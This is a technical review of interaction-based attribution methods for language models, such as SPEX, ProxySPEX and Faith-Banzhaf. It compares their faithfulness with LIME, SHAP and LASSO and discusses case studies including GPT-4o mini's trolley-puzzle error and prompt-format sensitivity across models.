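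There also seems to be no independent comparison of these methods yet. The ProxySHAP team includes the lead developers of SHAP-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ and the correction for single features.

### Accurate scores and accurate predictions

A low error in an index does not guarantee a high R², which measures how well an explanation predicts the model's outputs. For the three sentences that are useful only together, the exact Shapley interaction scores are 1/3 for each sentence and 1/2 for each pair. An estimator that returns these scores has no error, but adding them up predicts an output of 2.5 for the full input instead of 1, and R² over all eight masks is −6.6.

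The formula from KernelSHAP-IQ corrects this by subtracting half of each pair's score from the score of each of its two members. Each sentence's score is then −1/6, each pair's score stays at 1/2, and R² rises to 0.81. The formula combines the estimates in a way that suits prediction but doesn't make them more accurate.

A high R² does not guarantee accurate scores either. A proxy could almost perfectly predict the outputs for random masks that keep each feature with a probability of one half, and still give poor Shapley interactions. With 100 features, such a mask has less than a one in a billion chance of keeping fewer than 20, so the proxy's training data would not include prompts with so few features. Yet contexts with fewer than 20 features carry about a fifth of the weight in the Shapley interaction score of a pair.

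The CLIP experiments come closer to testing predictions, because the true scores were unavailable. Thies and colleagues explained 200 pairs of images and captions with pairwise Faith-Banzhaf scores, using between 1,000 and 100,000 queries. They added or removed features in each explanation's order of importance and measured how quickly the output changed. ProxySHAP without the correction did better than both ProxySPEX and the regression used in earlier work on this task. The correction did not improve the result and made the computation about ten times slower.

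On 30 of these inputs, they also measured R² and found that ProxySHAP needed far fewer queries than ProxySPEX to predict the outputs well. Their R² divides the squared error by the sum of the squared outputs, not by the variance. This gives higher values whenever the average output is not zero, so they cannot be compared with the values for SPEX and ProxySPEX in earlier sections.

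## Do interactions explain outputs more faithfully than marginal attributions?

An explanation that scores each feature alone has a maximum R² on any given prompt, and the maximum follows from Parseval's identity. An additive surrogate g consists of a constant and one term per feature, so its Fourier coefficients G(T) are zero for every set of two or more features. Its average squared error over all masks is therefore

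Σ (F(T) − G(T))², over sets of at most one feature

\+ Σ F(T)², over sets of two or more features

Good scores can reduce the first sum to zero, but no choice of scores affects the second. The variance of the output is the sum of F(T)² over all non-empty sets. Dividing the error by it gives

R² ≤ Σ F({i})² / Σ F(T)²

where the numerator runs over single features and the denominator over all non-empty sets. For "never" and "fails", the ceiling is (9/16 + 1/16) / (35/16) = 2/7, or 0.29, which is what the least-squares surrogate achieved. SHAP, LIME and LASSO cannot exceed it either, however many queries they use.

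If the only effect in a prompt is an AND of d features, the ceiling is d / (2ᵈ − 1), which is 0.67 for two features, 0.43 for three and 0.16 for five. An OR has the same ceilings, and a parity pattern on two or more features has a ceiling of 0. If the output is just a sum of separate feature effects, the ceiling is 1 and interactions add nothing.

### SPEX against LIME

Kang and colleagues measured R² on movie reviews, HotpotQA and DROP, using about 16,000 to 43,000 queries per input. The table shows some of their length groups. The gain is in points (hundredths of R²), and the last column gives the result for Faith-Banzhaf at the highest order they could compute.

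| Input | SPEX | LIME | Gain | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 17 | 1.00 (order 4) |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 26 | 0.90 (order 2) |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | 19 | – |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 12 | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 49 | 0.84 (order 4) |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.39 | 28 | 0.72 (order 3) |
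| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 13 | 0.59 (order 2) |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 10 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 29 | 0.53 (order 2) |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 24 | – |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | 5 | – |

SPEX predicted the outputs better than LIME in every group, including those not shown. According to the SPEX paper's abstract, the advantage is up to 20% for large inputs. In the groups too long for any interaction index, the advantage ranged from 5 to 24 points.

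LIME was already close to the best that an additive model can do. Banzhaf values, which Kang and colleagues estimated by regression, came within two points of LIME in every group except HotpotQA with 16 to 31 sentences, where they reached 0.49 and LIME reached 0.39. The regression had more than 20 queries per feature, so estimation error should lower its score by about two points at most. Nearly all of the variance it misses must therefore come from interactions. This missed variance is about 37% of the total for reviews of 128 to 255 words, and SPEX captured roughly half of it. SPEX captured about a fifth of the interaction variance for HotpotQA with 64 to 127 sentences, and less than a tenth for DROP with 256 to 511 words.

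The 49-point gain on short HotpotQA questions is the most impressive in the table, but it has the least practical use because, for up to 14 features, running every mask takes no more queries than SPEX and gives all the interactions exactly. Many of the test masks would also have appeared among the training masks. The SPEX surrogates for these questions had 108 coefficients on average, while an additive explanation has at most 16, including the constant. Longer reviews are a fairer comparison. For reviews of 128 to 255 words, SPEX used an average of 114 coefficients, fewer than the number of words, and still gained 19 points.

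Faith-Banzhaf was about as accurate as SPEX wherever it could run, and slightly better in two of the HotpotQA groups. This supports the case for interactions, because a different method of estimating them also beat the additive explanations. SPEX's advantage is that it also works on long inputs.

The differences between neighbouring groups are uncertain because the groups are small. Each group of reviews contains 20 examples, and the 100 DROP paragraphs are spread over several groups. Kang and colleagues report averages without standard errors, so a gain of 5 points on DROP could be partly due to chance.

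### ProxySPEX and SPEX against LASSO

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX, SPEX and LASSO on long reviews, HotpotQA, DROP and captioned images, using budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8 times n · log₂ n queries and 1,000 test masks per input. ProxySPEX had a higher R² than LASSO even at the smallest budget, and its lead grew with each increase because LASSO stopped improving. Butler and colleagues reported an average advantage of about 15% to 25%, but didn't specify whether this means points of R² or a relative gain. If LASSO's R² is 0.5, a 20% advantage would give ProxySPEX an R² of 0.7 under the first reading and 0.6 under the second.

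LASSO levels off because it is already close to the additive ceiling. Suppose that ceiling is 0.6 for a prompt with 100 features. The smallest budget already provides 13 masks per feature, enough for an ordinary regression to come within about 0.03 of the ceiling. At the largest budget, it would come within 0.01. More queries can therefore add little unless a method can still learn interactions.

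SPEX was competitive with LASSO only at the larger budgets. With 100 sentences, even the largest budget allows only five switches, so SPEX must sort all the coefficients into 32 bins per group. LASSO has only 101 numbers to estimate, which the data can support at these budgets, so its simpler explanation does better than SPEX's richer one.

The ProxySPEX paper is inconsistent about which language models produced its question-answering results. The main text names Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for HotpotQA and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for DROP, but the appendix names Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 8-bit weights for both, which is the model that Kang and colleagues used. If the appendix is right, these experiments do not extend the faithfulness results to a larger language model.

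### Removing the most influential features

A second test asks each explanation to choose r features whose removal should change the output the most. The experimenter then removes them and measures the actual change:

|f(full) − f(after removal)| / |f(full)|

Interactions matter for faithfulness because inputs can be redundant. Suppose that either of two sentences adds 10 to a score, but having both adds no more, and that a third sentence independently adds 6. The Banzhaf values are 5, 5 and 6. If we use these values to choose two sentences to remove, we remove the third sentence and one of the redundant pair, and the score falls by 6. If we also account for the interaction, we remove both members of the pair, and the score falls by 10.

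Finding the best r features is easy with additive scores but hard with interactions, because the value of removing one feature depends on the others. Butler and colleagues turn the search into an integer program. They convert the surrogate to AND effects and give each AND a 0-or-1 variable, constrained to be 1 exactly when the mask keeps all of that AND's features. With only a few hundred coefficients, the program takes negligible time to solve compared with the queries.

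In Kang and colleagues' version of the test, SPEX did about as well as second-order interaction indices on reviews, and it did better than all other methods on HotpotQA and DROP inputs with 32 to 63 features. On longer inputs, it beat the marginal methods. Butler and colleagues ran the test after collecting 8 · n · log₂ n masks and reported that the features ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than those LASSO selected.

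SPEX did better than LASSO on reviews but not on the other three tasks. Butler and colleagues attribute its failure on those three to too few masks. Text length may explain part of the difference, since a 400-word review gets a budget of about 27,700 masks, enough for seven switches. But SPEX also failed to beat LASSO on the DROP paragraphs, which in this experiment were just as long as the reviews.

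The removal results provide evidence beyond R² because the surrogates were trained on prompts with about half of their features missing, while this test removes only a few. Both papers show the results mainly as curves, so it is hard to state precisely how large the advantage is for a particular r.

### Recovering the sentences that people marked

In HotpotQA, humans labeled the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues took the ten highest-ranked interactions for each question, calculated what share of each interaction's sentences were labeled, and averaged the shares. SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap at every number of training masks, and came close to its best score with few masks.

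In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. There are 341,376 possible triples, so this is very unlikely to be luck, although it is a single example selected for the paper.

The test does not compare interactions with marginal attributions, because it includes no marginal method. It couldn't easily separate them anyway. Three sets that each contain one labelled sentence score as well as three sets that contain all the labelled sentences together, so an additive method that ranked those sentences first would also do well. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* raises a related objection, that the annotations form a flat list while the explanation consists of combinations. (The paper is not an independent assessment of SPEX, since Bin Yu is a co-author of both.)

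Human labels also mark the sentences a reader would need, which may not be the ones the model used. HotpotQA is based on Wikipedia, so a language model may remember the answer. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), removing the selected sentences had a limited effect for every attribution method tested, because the models could still write plausible text from memory. When a model answers from memory, an explanation that ignores the labelled sentences could be accurate.

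### Why SHAP has a negative R²

SHAP did far worse than LIME in the same experiments. Its average R² fell from 0.62 on the shortest reviews to −17.31 on the longest. These numbers are poor evidence against marginal attributions in general, because SHAP's scores must add up to the output on the full prompt but don't have to predict the output when half the prompt is missing.

The ten interchangeable sentences from earlier are an extreme case of this mismatch. Each has a Shapley value of 1/10, which is a reasonable division of the credit. Used as a surrogate, these scores predict an output of about 0.5 when half of the sentences are missing, but the real output is still 1. Because the output is 1 for nearly every mask, always guessing the average would be almost perfect. The Shapley surrogate does far worse than that, with an R² of about −280.

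The comparisons with LIME, Banzhaf values and LASSO therefore deserve more weight. Those methods fit the outputs directly, yet they are less faithful than SPEX when SPEX has enough queries.

### Prompts that are mostly intact

The test masks in both papers come from the same distribution as the training masks for LASSO, Banzhaf regression and ProxySPEX. Using new masks guards against overfitting but does not show how well an explanation predicts other kinds of changes. Someone who wants to know why a model answered as it did may care more about the effect of removing one or two sentences than half of them.

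The choice of masks can change the ranking of methods. The table gives R² for the "never" and "fails" example, first with masks that keep each word 50% of the time, then with masks that keep it 90% of the time.

| Surrogate | Masks keep 50% | Masks keep 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | −0.43 | 0.40 |
| Additive, fitted to 50% masks | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Best additive surrogate for those masks | 0.29 | 0.89 |
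| With the interaction | 1 | 1 |

When few words are masked, Shapley values predict outputs better than the additive surrogate fitted to half-masked sentences. The highest faithfulness an additive surrogate can reach also rises from 0.29 to 0.89, because both interacting words are usually present and so their interaction rarely varies. If only one feature is ever missing, an additive surrogate is exact when each feature's score equals the change in output caused by removing it.

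The large gains in R² therefore apply to heavily masked prompts, and the gains near the original prompt are probably smaller. The interaction surrogate in the table is exact in both columns only because it is complete. An incomplete surrogate has no such guarantee, and the same 18% of missing variance could matter more or less near the full prompt. The removal tests suggest that SPEX and ProxySPEX keep some of their advantage there. Measuring R² at several masking rates would check this more directly and would require only new test masks.

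### Damaged text

Masking half of a review also produces unnatural text. The language experiments with SPEX and ProxySPEX replaced masked text with the unknown-word token, so the explanations partly describe how the model reacts to that token.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out parts of an image pushed classifiers towards unrelated classes and made it harder for them to use the parts that remained. The resulting LIME explanations were inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, so they can drop the missing patches, which greatly reduced this bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) instead corrects the shift that masking causes in a model's predictions.

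*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned for one classification task are fairly resilient to corrupted inputs, whichever replacement is used, while general instruction-following models are less resilient. By this account, the results on reviews are more trustworthy than those on HotpotQA and DROP, because the DistilBERT model was fine-tuned for sentiment and the Llama models were not fine-tuned for their tasks. The paper recommends replacing words with alternatives written by another language model, which keeps the text natural.

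*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of interventions and the model was trained on inputs changed in the same way. R² measures only the first condition. Nothing in the SPEX or ProxySPEX papers suggests that the models were trained on text with half of the words replaced, so the explanations in those papers would fail the second.

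The interactions are not necessarily artefacts. If a model simply became less confident as more placeholders appeared, additive surrogates would capture most of the effect. With 100 features, nearly all random masks keep between 35 and 65, and over such a narrow range a smooth effect of the number of placeholders is almost linear, so it is close to a sum of equal contributions from each feature. But if a model started to treat the text as unreadable below some number of words, the sudden change could produce many interactions unrelated to the text's meaning. Neither paper tests a second placeholder, so the size of such effects is unknown.

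Which marginal method performs best can depend on the test, even with the same model and data. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested five marginal methods for scoring words on a decision model with 0.8 billion parameters. In one task, removing the words that a variant of SHAP ranked highest lowered the model's probability by 0.664 under the standard test and by 0.598 when a mask token replaced them. The same method ranked first in both cases. In a medical triage task, though, LIME did best when the test removed the top-ranked words, while the SHAP variant did best when the test kept only those words.

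### The choice of output score

Whether two features interact can depend on the scale of the score. Suppose the log-odds of an answer start at −4 and two sentences each add 3. The table converts these log-odds to the other two common scales.

| Sentences kept | Log-odds | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −4 | 0.02 | −4.0 |
| either one | −1 | 0.27 | −1.3 |
| both | 2 | 0.88 | −0.1 |
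| Interaction | 0 | 0.36 | −1.5 |

The two sentences do not interact in log-odds, but they are synergistic in probability and look redundant in log-probability. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so log-probability levels off as the model becomes confident, and the second sentence appears to add less than the first.

This complicates the comparison between tasks. The recorded score for reviews was a logit, which has no upper limit, while for HotpotQA and DROP it was the average log-probability of the original response. Some of the interactions in question answering could therefore come from the flattening, and an additive surrogate might do better if it predicted log-odds, the scale *ContextCite* uses. The need to combine facts from several sentences is probably a larger cause, but there is no published comparison of SPEX or ProxySPEX on both scales that would separate the two causes.

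R² also doesn't show how much the output varies. If a model has memorized the answer to a question, masking the context might change the output only slightly. A surrogate could explain 90% of that variation, for an R² of 0.9, even though the context hardly matters. Reporting the output's standard deviation alongside R² would reveal such cases.

### What single scores can tell a user

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that SHAP can also fail to show whether a feature matters or which way it pushes the output. SHAP's defenders can accept a low R² and argue that its scores are meant for questions like these. The paper considers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the output and the average output on some baseline inputs.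 It is linear in the paper's sense if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

For any such method, they prove that a user who sees only the scores may do no better than random guessing at deciding between two possible behaviours of the model near an input, such as whether its output rises or falls as a feature increases. The proof works by changing the model far from the input. Because a complete score has to account for the whole difference from the baseline, these changes can move the score to any value while the behaviour near the input stays the same. A model whose output rises with the feature can therefore have the same score as one whose output falls.

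The theorem assumes that the model class is flexible enough to allow such changes, which holds for most neural networks, and that the feature can vary continuously or at least take more than a few values. It covers only complete and linear methods, so Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, is too broad.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight tabular and image datasets. They asked whether a user could use the scores to tell which way to change a feature, and to tell whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

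The theorem does not apply directly to masking, where each feature has only two values, but a similar ambiguity exists. Different models can have the same Shapley values, as in the example with "never" and "fails". A complete set of interactions distinguishes such models because it determines the output on every mask. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can succeed.

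An incomplete set of interactions is less reliable. An R² of 0.82 measures average fit across masks, so the prediction for the one mask a user cares about could still be wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. To find out whether an answer depends on a particular sentence, a user can run the model with and without it, which takes two queries instead of thousands.

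Direct queries work less well when the user does not yet know what to ask. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, removing one word at a time gave worse rankings than LIME or SHAP when the test removed several words together. If ten sentences are interchangeable, removing one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Users can therefore sensibly use interaction explanations to find candidates, then check them with a few extra runs.

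### Predicting outputs and explaining a computation

Even a perfect surrogate describes only what the model outputs on masked inputs, not how it computes those outputs. Some papers blur this distinction when they use the word "fidelity". For example, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) supports its AND–OR explanations with a proof that they can predict a model's outputs on all 2ⁿ masks, but the proof doesn't show anything about the model's internal steps.

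Evidence about internal steps requires changing something inside the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the SHAP scores of 116 internal features with the effects of changing those features directly. With a linear classifier, the correlation was 0.26 for the size of the effect and −0.05 for its direction, so the scores weakly indicated how much a feature mattered but not the direction of its effect. This shows that an attribution method with attractive mathematical properties can still predict the effects of interventions badly. The study tested only individual scores for internal features, and interaction explanations of prompts have not had a comparable test.

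Studies of language models also measure faithfulness in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) removes parts of the input in order of importance and measures how quickly the output changes. Its method, which traces influence through the text a model generates, beat the baseline in all 40 tests on two datasets, by 11% on average. The study does not report R² over random masks, so these figures don't show whether the method is more or less faithful than SPEX.

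The graph method addresses a limitation of the experiments with SPEX and ProxySPEX, which score the original response as a whole. If a model writes out reasoning steps before its answer, those steps stay fixed in every masked run. The model's earlier conclusions therefore remain in its context when it scores the final answer, even if the mask has removed the sentences they came from. A sentence that affected the answer only through those conclusions could then seem to have little effect.

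## What have interaction explanations shown about particular models?

Most research on interactions tests the methods for finding them. A few studies use those methods to learn about a model, such as why it fails a puzzle or why its answers change when someone reformats the question.

### A puzzle that GPT-4o mini gets wrong

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it by pulling a lever. Kang and colleagues altered the story so that the trolley was heading away from the five people and pulling the lever might strain the bystander, who had not stretched, so there was no reason to pull it. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small closed model from 2024, whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true or false. It wrongly answered "False" 92.1% of the time.

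To explain the error, they masked words in the story but not in the question, and recorded the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". If these two answers share all the probability, the full prompt scores about −2.5. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley" and suggested that the last sentence, about the strain, helped the model. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words (the two occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever"), which separate scores cannot show.

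Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be over-fitted to the original puzzle. This is plausible because the four words evoke the original and do not include "away", the word that changes the correct answer. But a model that had never seen the trolley problem could show the same interaction if it misread any story about a lever. Telling the same story with a cart and a switch would help separate the two explanations. If the model made the same mistake and the matching words interacted just as strongly, familiarity with the puzzle would be an unlikely cause.

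### Attention heads and training images

ProxySPEX also works when the features are parts of a model instead of a prompt. Butler and colleagues applied it to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, masking a head by setting its output to zero. The value function was the model's accuracy on a set of US history questions. They studied three groups of three layers, at the start, middle and end of the network, with 96 heads in each group. They then used the results to choose which heads to keep. On new questions, the pruned models were more accurate than both the models pruned with LASSO and the best of 5,000 random selections.

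Interactions accounted for more of the variance in later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. About a third of all pairs among 96 heads are in the same layer, so only a share well above a third would suggest that these heads interact unusually often. The result comes from one model, one exam subject and nine of the model's 32 layers. Measuring accuracy can also create interactions. If removing either of two heads leaves the model's answer right but removing both makes it wrong, those heads interact in accuracy, even if their contributions to the underlying score add up.

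In another experiment, the features were training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The value function was a classifier's margin on one test image, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Each query is a complete training run, so Butler and colleagues reused existing runs. They found redundancies between training images that looked very similar and synergies between images of different classes, which can jointly shape the boundary between those classes. The published evidence is mainly examples for randomly chosen test images. The 50,000 training images form about 1.25 billion pairs, so 300,000 runs can reveal only the strongest interactions. Retraining the classifier with both images of a redundant pair removed would directly test that finding.

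### Interactions that different models share

Lou and colleagues asked whether language models from different developers use the same interactions. They compared pairs of open models from a list of 15, including several generations of Qwen and LLaMA, Falcon, Gemma, Phi-4 and the older BERT-large. For each pair and prompt, they picked a next token that both models ranked highly, then computed the AND and OR interactions that contributed to its score. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign.

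Shared interactions were a minority. Each predicted token had on average 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 that were not shared, depending on the models. But the shared ones were stronger on average, involved fewer words and mostly raised the token's score, while the others largely cancelled each other out. Lou and colleagues measure this cancellation with the uncancelled ratio, the size of the net effect divided by the sum of the absolute effects.

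They also calculated what part of the prediction came from shared interactions:

κ = |net shared effect| / (|net shared effect| + |net non-shared effect|)

Lou and colleagues found that κ ranged from 61% to 77% among models they call relatively advanced, such as Qwen3-8B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, including between models of different families. It was lower for BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and Falcon-7B. They conclude that advanced models may be converging on a common set of inference patterns, though they call the experiments preliminary.

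A high κ doesn't require much overlap. Suppose the shared interactions add 2 to a score, while the others add 10 and subtract 9. Then κ is 2/3, even though the non-shared effects have a total size of 19. (The paper describes its range as "more than 2/3", which is not true of the 61%.)

Some of the other differences would appear even if two models had nothing in common. Ten words form 55 sets of one or two words but 252 sets of five. Two random selections of ten small sets would share 1.8 sets on average, compared with 0.4 for two random selections of ten five-word sets. Shared interactions therefore tend to have low order by chance alone.

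The definition also favours interactions that don't cancel. Both models rank the chosen token highly, so most of the interactions' effects are probably positive. The table assumes that 70% are positive in each model, that their signs are independent between the models, and that all effects have the same size.

| Interactions salient in both models | Share that is positive | Uncancelled ratio |
|---|---|---|
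| All | 70% | 0.40 |
| Same sign in both (shared) | 84% | 0.69 |
| Opposite signs (not shared) | 50% | 0 |

Interactions in the shared group cancel each other much less, even though the models in this calculation agree only by chance. The real non-shared group also contains interactions that are salient in only one model, so its ratio would not be exactly 0.

Chance cannot easily explain the largest overlaps. If two models each had 80 salient interactions chosen at random from the 2,046 possible ANDs and ORs, they would share about three, half of them with matching signs. An average of 22 is far above that, but an average of 2 is not. A better baseline would randomly shuffle the ten words in one model's interactions, which keeps the interactions' orders and signs but breaks any real correspondence. Lou and colleagues report no such baseline.

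The comparison between stronger and weaker models has other limitations. BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words instead of continuing a text, which could explain their low agreement with the rest. One of the advanced models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, is built on a LLaMA model, so its similarity to LLaMA3-8B is poor evidence that the two converged independently. Lou and colleagues also used only 40 prompts, from financial texts and Wikipedia, and did not compare every pair of models.

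It would be useful to know that a prediction rests on interactions that several models share, since Lou and colleagues suggest that interactions found in only one model are often over-fitted patterns. Testing this would require checking whether predictions with a high κ are correct more often, which they did not do.

### Why formatting changes an answer

Language models sometimes change their answer when a prompt's wording or format changes but its meaning does not. Qin and colleagues tested 50 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from the ARC and MMLU benchmarks. They put each question into five templates that differed only in details such as "Answers:" or "ANSWERS::" and "A." or "A)". The features were the words of the question and the options, and only these were masked. They ran each model on every combination of masked and unmasked words, so a question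 with 13 such words took 8,192 runs per template, or 40,960 per model across the five templates. They do not state how many questions they used.

To compare two templates, they calculate a score for each interaction from its effects a and b under the two templates:

|a − b| / [ (|a| + |b|) / 2 ]

Each interaction gets a score for how much its effect changes between two templates. The score is 0 if the effect stays the same, 0.67 if it doubles and 2 if it disappears or changes sign. The model's Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS) is the average score over interactions, questions and pairs of templates. It includes every interaction that exceeds a tenth of the maximum size under at least one of the two templates.

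IPS ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. These are large changes, since an effect would have to shrink to less than a quarter of its size to score even 1.268. When the answer changed between templates, about half of the salient interactions changed sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% kept their sign and roughly their size.

The threshold probably exaggerates the instability. An interaction just above it under one template and near zero under the other scores almost 2, even though its effect is small under both. Changing the threshold hardly affected the ranking of the models (the average rank correlation was 0.99 across 16 settings), so comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute values.

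Lower sensitivity was associated with instruction fine-tuning, larger model size, a dense architecture and examples in the prompt. The table shows IPS on ARC for three series of fine-tuned models.

| Series | 7 billion parameters | 13–14 billion | 32 billion | 70–72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 Chat | 1.691 | 1.541 | – | 1.433 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 1.565 | 1.454 | 1.430 | 1.268 |
| OLMo-2 Instruct | 1.629 | 1.631 | 1.623 | – |

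Model size made a clear difference for Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 but almost none for OLMo-2 above 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning lowered IPS from 1.655 to 1.473 for Llama-3-8B and had a similar effect on nearly every other model, though OLMoE was a small exception.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its components, called experts. Mixture-of-experts models were usually more sensitive to changes of format, even compared with dense models that use a similar number of parameters per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which uses 3 billion parameters per token, had a sensitivity score of 1.580, compared with 1.483 for the dense Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Qin and colleagues suggest that changing the format may send the same question to different experts. Recording which experts each prompt activates would test this.

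Adding a solved example to the prompt also lowered IPS, and further examples lowered it by less. Qin and colleagues tested this on the two templates that had differed most without examples, a choice that may slightly exaggerate the improvement.

Additional experiments, mainly with Llama-2 models, used open-ended instructions and real rewording, such as "Select from the list below" for "Identify from the following list". The reported conclusions were the same. Rewording makes the comparison harder, though, because it replaces some of the words that serve as features, and someone has to decide which words correspond, such as "Select" and "Identify".

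Qin and colleagues propose that all four factors work in the same way, by mainly stabilizing interactions among few words and barely changing those among more than two thirds of the words. But Möbius coefficients amplify measurement error for large sets of words, so interactions among many words could score close to the maximum of 2 in every model. Only interactions among few words would then be measured precisely enough to show an improvement.

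It is also unclear how far interactions explain why an answer changes. They show which combinations of words had a different effect, but not what in the model caused the difference. A more demanding test would be to use the unstable interactions from one set of questions to predict which new questions will get different answers under another template.

Interactions can also be unstable when the answer stays the same. This instability matters in practice only if it predicts later errors, for example under a sixth template. Qin and colleagues show that models with lower IPS also give more consistent answers, but they compared whole models, so their result does not show that IPS can identify the individual questions at risk.

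### Can people use a list of interactions?

Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to parse than scores for single features, and Kang and colleagues write that going through them by hand can be slow. Both papers call for better visualizations.

Examples from Lou and colleagues show that some interactions are harder to interpret than others. In an easy case, "strong" and "spatial" together raise the score of "variation" as the next word by 0.87. In a harder one, the presence of "fly" or "airspace" lowers the score of "rules" by 0.53, although "rules" seems likely to appear in a text about airspace. The list of interactions includes no explanation for this, and a typical prompt has dozens of entries.

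Readers also have to combine entries to answer simple questions, such as how removing a word changes the score. In the invented example of "never fails", removing "never" lowers the score by 4, because this removes both the word's own AND effect of −1 and the pair's effect of +5. A reader who looked only at the entry for "never" would expect the score to rise. With 100 interactions, this arithmetic is best done by software, such as the program that Butler and colleagues use to find the most influential features to remove.

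Neither the SPEX paper nor the ProxySPEX paper tests its explanations on readers. The overlap with human-labelled sentences in HotpotQA shows that SPEX can find sentences people consider relevant, but not that people understand the model better after seeing its explanations. A study could test this by giving some people a list of interactions and others a list of single-feature scores, then asking both groups to predict the model's answer to a changed prompt. The group given interactions could predict less accurately, despite the interactions' higher R², if readers make more mistakes when combining them.

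### Access to closed models

Of these cases, only the trolley problem uses a closed model. It suits one because the answer is a single word, so each query only needs to return the log-probabilities of "True" and "False". For a longer response, the interface must return the probability of the entire original response after each masked prompt.

If no probabilities were available, an experimenter could sample one answer per mask and score "True" as 1 and "False" as 0, but sampling noise would hide many interactions. With eight switches, each bin in SPEX averages 256 outputs, so its random error would be as large as 0.03. An AND effect of four words that changes the probability of "True" by 0.4 has Fourier coefficients of only 0.025. More switches or repeated samples would reduce the noise but require more queries, and the 47-word altered trolley story already needs up to 27,648 with eight switches.

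The methods in the other cases require the model's weights, which an ordinary interface does not provide. Butler and colleagues switch off attention heads. Lou and colleagues mask a word by replacing the numbers that represent it inside the network. They say they left out larger models and closed frontier models because of the computation required.

The cases all involve smaller or older models. The largest is a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the only closed one is GPT-4o mini. In Qin and colleagues' study, larger models were less sensitive in most series, so the instability they measured may be lower in today's most capable models. But many of those could be mixture-of-experts models, which would tend to raise it.
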